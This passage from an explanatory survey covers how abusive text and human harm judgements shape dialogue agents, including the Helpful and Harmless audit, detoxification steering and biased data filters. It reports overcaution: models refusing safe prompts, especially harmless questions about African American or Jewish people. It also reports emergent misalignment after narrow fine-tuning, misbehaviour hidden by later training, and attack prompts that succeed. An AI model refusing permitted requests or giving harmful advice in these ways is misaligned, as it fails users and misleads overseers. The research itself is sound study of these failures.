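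This is mildly reassuring about collections of real posts, which rarely look like an assistant's answers, but less so about machine-written collections such as Toxigen or real posts that a developer has rewritten as polished replies. The web documents were also not a hate speech dataset, so posts attacking real groups could have a different effect.

Training on vulgar text can make a model misbehave somewhat even when the text attacks nobody. Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano on 200 correct answers with a toilet theme, such as advice to buy a litter box for a new cat. The model then occasionally gave harmful replies, including advice to mix household cleaning products. A control model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions gave harmful replies less often. The comparison is imperfect because the toilet-themed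 answers had a lower probability under the original model, so training on them probably changed it more.

Replies can also be acceptable in their original context but harmful in another. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own context, but fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned replies on gender equality from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. A misogyny dataset might pose a similar risk if it included a sexist character's lines from a novel, which are fine in fiction but could affect the career advice the model gives women. Checking each text by itself would not reveal this problem.

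The direct risk is therefore better established than the indirect one. A model trained to reproduce sexist replies will become more likely to write them, because the training rewards doing so. It is an open question whether the model would also start giving dangerous medical advice.

### Toxic text in pretraining

Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data because a model can't easily imitate text it was never trained on. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that some toxic text can help, provided developers later train or steer the model away from toxicity.

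Their explanation concerns how a model stores ideas. A language model represents concepts as directions in its internal activity, and it has more concepts than independent directions, so some must overlap. For a concept *i* with direction *v*ᵢ, the researchers measured this overlap as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*.

A value of 0 means the concept has its own direction, and 1 means it shares its direction completely. If toxicity overlaps heavily with a concept such as informal language, suppressing toxicity will also damage the model's informal writing. In a tiny artificial model, rare patterns overlapped less with others when they appeared more often in the training data.

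The team then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on the same clean web text plus different amounts of 4chan posts, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. Simple classifiers based on the model's internal activity were about one percentage point better at recognising toxic text in the 25% version than in the clean one. A few parts of the 25% version recognised toxicity especially well, which matters more for steering.

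The researchers steered a model by shifting the activity of 30 of its internal components away from the toxic direction as it generated text. The table compares this with other methods, using prompts from Toxigen. Perspective scored the replies for toxicity from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better for both toxicity and loss. Preference data consists of pairs of replies in which one is marked as better.

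| Method applied after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preference data | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

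Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With each correction, it was less toxic than the clean model, although supervised fine-tuning made little difference. Weak steering worked particularly well, cutting toxicity by two-thirds with almost no increase in loss. Strong steering raised the loss much more, to 3.23. At that loss, the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 25 equally likely tokens, compared with 14 at a loss of 2.62.

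With steering, the benefit peaked at around 10% 4chan text, and adding more made the model more toxic again. Steering also gave some protection against attack prompts, which succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models without it. With strong steering, they succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one.

Li, Chen and colleagues describe this as a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. They tested one small model with two training runs per mixture, and they advise developers to find the right amount of toxic text for their own models. The toxicity scores came from Perspective, whose reliability here is doubtful because it performed poorly on the Toxigen-based posts of Suvarna and colleagues.

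The benefit also depends on the correction staying in place. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without steering, and the result would be more toxic than if the developer had filtered the data. Later fine-tuning could also undo the correction. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed how AI systems appeared in pretraining text, which improved models' initial behaviour, but all four versions became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. That work did not vary the amount of toxic text, so it is only indirect evidence that fine-tuning could undo the advantage from 4chan data.

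GPT-4chan and the Olmo models learned from posts on similar subjects, but at different stages of training. Kilcher trained GPT-4chan on 4chan posts last, so their style dominated its replies. In the Olmo models' training data, 4chan posts were a small part of a broad mixture, and the researchers then suppressed the style. The Olmo finding therefore does not support fine-tuning a finished agent to write abusive replies.

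### Safer ways to train on abusive text

The safest way to use these datasets is usually to train a separate detector, which can screen users' messages and the agent's replies. This keeps abusive text out of the agent's training, and the operator can replace the detector without retraining the agent. But the detector's biases affect what users see. If it wrongly flags African American English, the agent may change the subject when a Black user says something harmless.

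Developers can also train a model on abusive text with the label attached. Li, Chen and colleagues tested two such methods, which other researchers had proposed in 2023. MEDA adds a toxicity score to each pretraining text, and INST adds a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. Users then prompt the model for non-toxic text.

| Pretraining method | Toxicity on Toxigen prompts | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
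|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, no labels | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Toxicity score added (MEDA) | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| Sentence added (INST) | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |

With INST, labels more than halved toxicity on Toxigen, whose prompts concern social groups, but hardly reduced it on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished sentences that tend to get toxic endings. The method also has an obvious weakness, since the model learns what to write after a "toxic" label as well as a "non-toxic" one, and a user could ask for abuse by supplying the "toxic" label.

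Pairing abusive prompts with good replies keeps a model from learning to imitate the abuse, because it is trained to produce only the replies. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) describes fine-tuning for counterspeech (replies that challenge hate). The training data combined a curated set of hateful posts and counterspeech replies with 5,020 Reddit conversations in which people had written interventions. It also included about 5,000 pairs of comments and replies from political forums, to teach the model how Reddit users talk.

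These replies also need checking. The researchers warn that a model could pick up a toxic or confrontational style from them, and they scored all three datasets with Perspective to assess the risk. Someone who answers a racist post with insults may be right to oppose it, but an agent trained on that reply would learn to insult people. Developers should also include harmless posts about the same groups. If every prompt that mentions Muslims is hateful, the agent may learn to lecture anyone who asks about Ramadan.

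Real conversations are hard to clean completely, so some developers try to repair the model afterwards. *Optimus* (2025) describes a defence against toxicity that chatbots pick up during fine-tuning, and its experiments include further training on preference data. Wang and colleagues found that a short repair could be enough for emergent misalignment. They trained the GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code for 35 more steps, with four good examples in each. Misaligned replies fell to 0.1% when the examples were secure code and to 0.5% when they were correct health advice.

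Later training on good data may only hide the problem. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that such training could remove misbehaviour from general tests but leave it intact on prompts that resembled the original training. Diluting the bad data with good data had the same weakness. Developers who discover that an agent has learned from abusive replies should therefore test it on conversations like those in the dataset, including the kinds of prompt that came before the abuse. If the misbehaviour returns, going back to a copy from before the fine-tuning is safer than adding more good examples.

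## Dialogue agents trained on human judgements of harm

An agent that learns by imitation treats every example reply as a good one, so developers use preference training to teach it which replies are better. Annotators read two replies to the same message and mark the better one, and the agent learns to favour similar replies. But when annotators have to choose the less harmful reply, their choice doesn't show whether that reply is harmless.

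### How preference training works

Developers usually turn the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking competitors by the results of their contests. If replies A and B have the scores *s*(A) and *s*(B), the chance that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*(B) − *s*(A))).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so two very different pairs can look the same:

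| Pair | Better reply's score | Worse reply's score | Chance of choosing the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite refusal and an insult | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| An insult and a threat | −5 | −7 | 88% |

The scores have no zero point that separates harmful replies from harmless ones, because adding 100 to both scores in the second row would fit the annotators' choices equally well. Training treats an insult preferred to a threat the same way as a refusal preferred to an insult. It could correct this only if annotators had also compared the insult with an acceptable reply to the same message.

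In the original method, developers train a separate reward model to predict the scores, and then train the agent to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model, because it defines the score of a reply *y* to a prompt *x* as

*s*(*y*) = β log [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*)],

where *p* is the probability the agent now gives the reply, *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β is a constant. Training widens the gap between the two scores, which can happen because the better reply becomes more common or because the worse one becomes rarer. Developers often fine-tune the agent on the preferred replies first. That stage is plain imitation, so a harmful reply that won its comparison becomes more likely.

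### Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset

The best-known public dataset of this kind is Helpful and Harmless, which Anthropic released in 2022. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the dataset, which by then had been cited more than 1,000 times and used to train more than 200 models.

The dataset has two parts. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, crowd workers asked a model for advice and chose the more helpful of two replies, considering quality, completeness and accuracy. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful of two replies, so the other became the preferred reply. Anthropic gave them no definition of harm because it wanted varied conversations.

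Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the workers' opening messages into ten clusters, including racist language, theft, privacy, violence and pranks. One cluster contained messages that could hardly provoke anything harmful, such as a question about whether time only flows forward. The dataset doesn't label severity, so a comparison about alphabet soup counts as much in training as one about a violent crime.

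The two parts also mention identity groups at different rates. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpful part. A model could therefore learn to link some identity terms with provocation, much as detectors learn to link them with hate.

The researchers then checked the preferred replies. They developed three categories from 400 conversations and applied them to a random 10% of the roughly 42,000 preferred conversations in the harmless part. The last column of the table extends their percentages to all 42,000.

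| Category | Share of the sample | Estimated number in 42,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model refuses, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% | 5,000 |
| Unhelpful: the model misunderstands, repeats the question or writes nonsense | 44.5% | 18,700 |
| Harmful: the model answers the harmful request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% | 18,400 |

A model that simply imitated these conversations would give nearly four harmful replies for every acceptable one when someone tried to provoke it. It would also fail to give a useful answer almost half the time.

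A worker could prefer a harmful reply when both options were harmful. In one example, a user posing as a detective wanted to frame a homeless man for murder. In the preferred reply, the model asked whether the detective had any homeless friends to frame instead. In the rejected one, it suggested accusing the man of an earlier killing as well.

The estimates depend on the researchers' own labels. Sampling error would change the number of harmful conversations by only about 600 in either direction, but people often disagree about what counts as harmful. When a second annotator labelled 400 conversations, roughly 30% of the labels differed (kappa was 0.50). The totals for each category barely changed, so the disagreements largely cancelled out. In one case, the annotators disagreed about whether it was harmful or acceptable for the model to say it would rather the Black Lives Matter movement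 were less confrontational.

Later datasets have partly addressed the problem that a preference between two replies doesn't show whether either is safe. For BeaverTails (2023), annotators first judged each reply as safe or unsafe in 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of replies. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, 45% of the preferred replies were still harmful. But developers can use the safety labels to leave out pairs in which both replies are unsafe, which they can't do with the preferences in Anthropic's dataset alone.

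### What three models learned from the dataset

To find out how the data affects a model, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They picked older models without extensive safety training so that they could attribute new refusals to the dataset. Each model learned first by imitating the preferred replies and then through DPO, on one of three versions of the data:

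- the helpful part alone, with 118,263 training examples
- the full dataset, with 160,800
- a filtered dataset, with 154,076, which left out every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms.

The models were tested on XSTest and generated 25 replies to each prompt. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that may look dangerous, such as a question about how to terminate a contract, and 200 unsafe ones.

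| Model | Training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful part | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

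The harmless part taught all three models to refuse, and they refused unsafe prompts much more often than safe ones. It also made GPT-2 less likely to produce abuse. On prompts that tend to draw toxic text, the chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 fell from 54% with the helpful part alone to 16% with the full dataset. The estimate based on imitation is therefore too pessimistic for preference training, because DPO also makes the rejected replies less likely.

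Some of the refusals look like the unhelpful replies in the data. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full dataset apologised and said it didn't understand. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of replies from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% when it was trained on the helpful part alone.

The researchers compared groups by inserting each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe and 25 unsafe prompts about discrimination from XSTest. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 Large refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people. For prompts with "young" and "older", the rates were 30% and 20%. If people asked the same harmless question about their own groups, the model would therefore be more than four times as likely to refuse the one about African Americans as the one about older people.

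Filtering out prompts with identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts for almost all the terms, which supports the idea that the models had linked those terms with harm. The researchers didn't propose filtering as a fix, and it wasn't a good one, because refusals of unsafe prompts also fell on XSTest as a whole. The gap between refusals of unsafe and safe prompts shrank from 27.5 to 26.0 percentage points for GPT-2 and from 28.2 to 22.2 for Pythia, and grew only for OPT, from 36.6 to 37.9. The experiment had no version with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, so part of the change may come from having less data.

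Adding ordinary questions about the affected groups, with good answers, to the helpful part of the training data seems more promising than removing mentions of those groups. Dixon and colleagues reduced a similar bias in a detector this way, but Chehbouni and colleagues did not test the method on dialogue agents.

### How much weight the refusal rates can bear

The models were already small and weak when the audit came out, and a larger model trained on the same data might have learned to distinguish an insult from a question about a group. The 92% figure comes from only 25 questions, all in XSTest's category of nonsensical discrimination against real groups. GPT-2 might have refused ordinary questions about African American history less often.

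The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can miss evasive replies and count confusion as refusal. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared phrase matching with one annotator's labels on 1,040 replies to attack prompts. The annotator labelled as harmful 41 of the 68 replies without a refusal phrase and seven of the replies with one. A low refusal rate on unsafe prompts is therefore only a rough guide to how much harm a model does.

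Whether a model is confused or refusing matters less when comparing its replies across groups. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) counts requests for more context as "soft refusals" when the prompts are the same in every condition, because a real need for context would not depend on the condition. The same reasoning applies to the GPT-2 result. If the model can interpret a question about older people but replies that it doesn't understand the same question about African Americans, the user who asked the second question is worse off whether or not the reply counts as a refusal.

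### The claimed trade-off between helpful and harmless

Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 papers that cite the dataset, chosen by Google Scholar's relevance ranking, to see how other researchers used it. Fewer than half were about safety. Only 16 appear in the groups of papers that used the data, and half of those used it to test new optimisation methods without addressing a safety question.

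About half of the surveyed papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as an unavoidable result of making agents safe. The two goals do sometimes conflict, since an agent can't both give and withhold instructions for killing someone. But refusing a harmless question because it contains the word "Muslim" makes an agent less helpful without protecting anyone. Chehbouni and colleagues attribute such failures to poor data and oversimplified goals.

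Later evidence partly supports them. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 openly available models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied harmfully with toxic ones. On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 0.16% of the toxic ones. Airavata, a model built for India, did badly on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%.

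However, a comparison across models can't rule out a trade-off within one model. In the GPT-2 experiment, the filtered data reduced refusals of both safe and unsafe prompts. Better data would improve the trade-off, but developers may still have to choose how cautious a model should be.

### Filtering training text with a biased detector

Judgements of harm also affect agents before preference training begins, because developers use word lists and toxicity classifiers to filter the pretraining data. If those tools are biased against African American English (AAE), the agent is trained on less of it and may be worse at understanding people who write that way.

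In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied this using C4, a huge collection of web pages. C4's creators had removed every page containing a word from a blocklist originally made to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions. The researchers recovered the removed pages and estimated which variety of English each used.

| Estimated variety of English | Share of pages removed |
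|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The blocklist also removed pages about medicine, science, law and politics. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by subject, and only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Of the identities they checked, the blocklist was most likely to remove mentions of sexual orientations. In a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. Most of the sampled pages did contain offensive or sexual material, so a careful filter might have removed many of them too.

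Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how biased toxicity labels affect a model by applying several detoxification methods to GPT-2. One method, further training on non-toxic comments only, is close to filtering. Others used a classifier or a second model to steer GPT-2's output away from toxicity. All relied on labels from the Civil Comments dataset, in which comments that mention minorities are more often toxic.

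They then measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a model to predict. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities. With another method, the gap between dialects widened as detoxification became stronger. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on white-aligned ones, and at the highest detoxification strength this ratio rose to almost 400.

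Few developers would use a setting that damages a model so badly, but the effect also appeared in ordinary use. Crowd workers compared how the detoxified models and the original GPT-2 continued 100 half-finished tweets. They found the detoxified versions less fluent, less faithful to the tweet's style and more likely to change the subject when the tweet was in AAE. Part of the general loss in quality probably came from training on news comments and testing on tweets.

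Xu and colleagues cite an earlier deployed system with the same kind of failure, Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Whether newer filters have the same gaps

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters on web text in AAE and in white mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the AAE text.

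Their other results make the cause less clear. They searched 12 pretraining collections for AAE and found it in at most 0.18% of the documents in each, and in only 0.007% in one widely used collection. In C4, its share was 0.11% without the blocklist and 0.07% with it, so the choice of websites limits AAE much more than this filter does.

The tool used to detect AAE is also unreliable on web pages. Both this study and the one by Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on tweets. When three native speakers of AAE checked documents from C4, they found features of AAE in only 23% of those with the tool's highest scores. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% removal rate may therefore partly reflect the removal of lyrics sites and spam. The comparison of the 16 filters may have the same problem, because it used only text that the same tool scored highly.

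Adding more text that the tool accepts could even do harm. The native speakers thought that 51% of the documents in filtered C4 with features of AAE were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. The native speakers also judged that about a quarter of the documents reinforced stereotypes, although they rarely agreed on which ones.

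Quality filters may be a bigger problem for queer slang than toxicity filters. *SLAyiNG* (2025) compared the scores that both kinds of filter gave to sentences containing slang terms with how well a small language model predicted those terms. Terms with low quality scores were harder for the model to predict, but toxicity scores made no significant difference. A developer who fixed only the toxicity classifier could therefore still remove the slang through quality filtering.

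Filtering also removes a larger share of text about women than about men, but the effect on the whole collection is small. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to web pages that name people listed in the database Wikidata. A list of mostly sexual words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Women's share of all mentions was 21.5% before filtering and 21.2% afterwards. One quality filter, however, removed more mentions of men, which raised women's share to 24.7%.

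The gap is partly due to what the pages contained. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, though it was not among the five most common occupations for Western women overall. A developer may have good reason to remove pornography, but doing so also leaves less training data about the women who work in it.

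*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) added three guardrails, models that check an agent's input and output for harmful content. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences mentioning different groups.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
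| Llama-Guard 3 (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates are far higher than they would be in a random sample of the web, because they cover only sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had already flagged. That selection also makes the gaps between groups hard to interpret. The list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans. Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of the same sentences, but it may have been reacting to their sexual content rather than the nationality. A test that changed only the group named in each sentence would separate the two explanations.

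Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept was about a Black woman who sang about sex in the early 1970s. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages are not general error rates. The students were deciding whether to remove text from a training set, which is a different question from whether an agent's reply is safe.

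Developers could answer many of these questions about their own filters, but few publish enough detail for others to check. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones often describe filtering in only a sentence or two, even when they use a standard documentation template.

### Unequal refusals in later models

Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people, compared with 8.6% across all groups. The slightly older Llama-3-8B refused to engage with a user who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory.

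Such refusals are much rarer in some larger models. The table gives refusal rates for the safe prompts in XSTest and for harmless prompts about social groups from Toxigen.

| Model | XSTest | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.0% | 3.4% |

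Model size alone doesn't explain the improvement, because Qwen's small model did about as well as its large one. Al Hasan and Biswas think differences in safety training matter more, since models from the same family tended to behave alike. They used a language model to identify refusals, and a second one from another company gave nearly identical refusal rates.

Unequal refusals therefore persisted after GPT-2, but they affected a much smaller share of harmless questions. Even when the overall rate is 2%, rates can differ widely between groups. Some of the "harmless" Toxigen prompts may also be hostile, since members of the groups concerned often disagree with outsiders about such posts. The 2026 audit covers only open models released by early 2025, so it can't show whether the leading agents of late 2026 still treat groups unequally.

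An agent can also protect some groups less than others. Airavata complied harmfully with 9.0% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any of the models. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models in general protect disabled people less, and suggest that safety data contains too few examples of abuse aimed at them. The evidence for this general pattern is weaker than the evidence about refusals, because most of the models complied harmfully with fewer than 1% of toxic Toxigen prompts and the two judges often disagreed about which replies were harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge put the rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, a tenfold difference that is larger than most gaps between groups.
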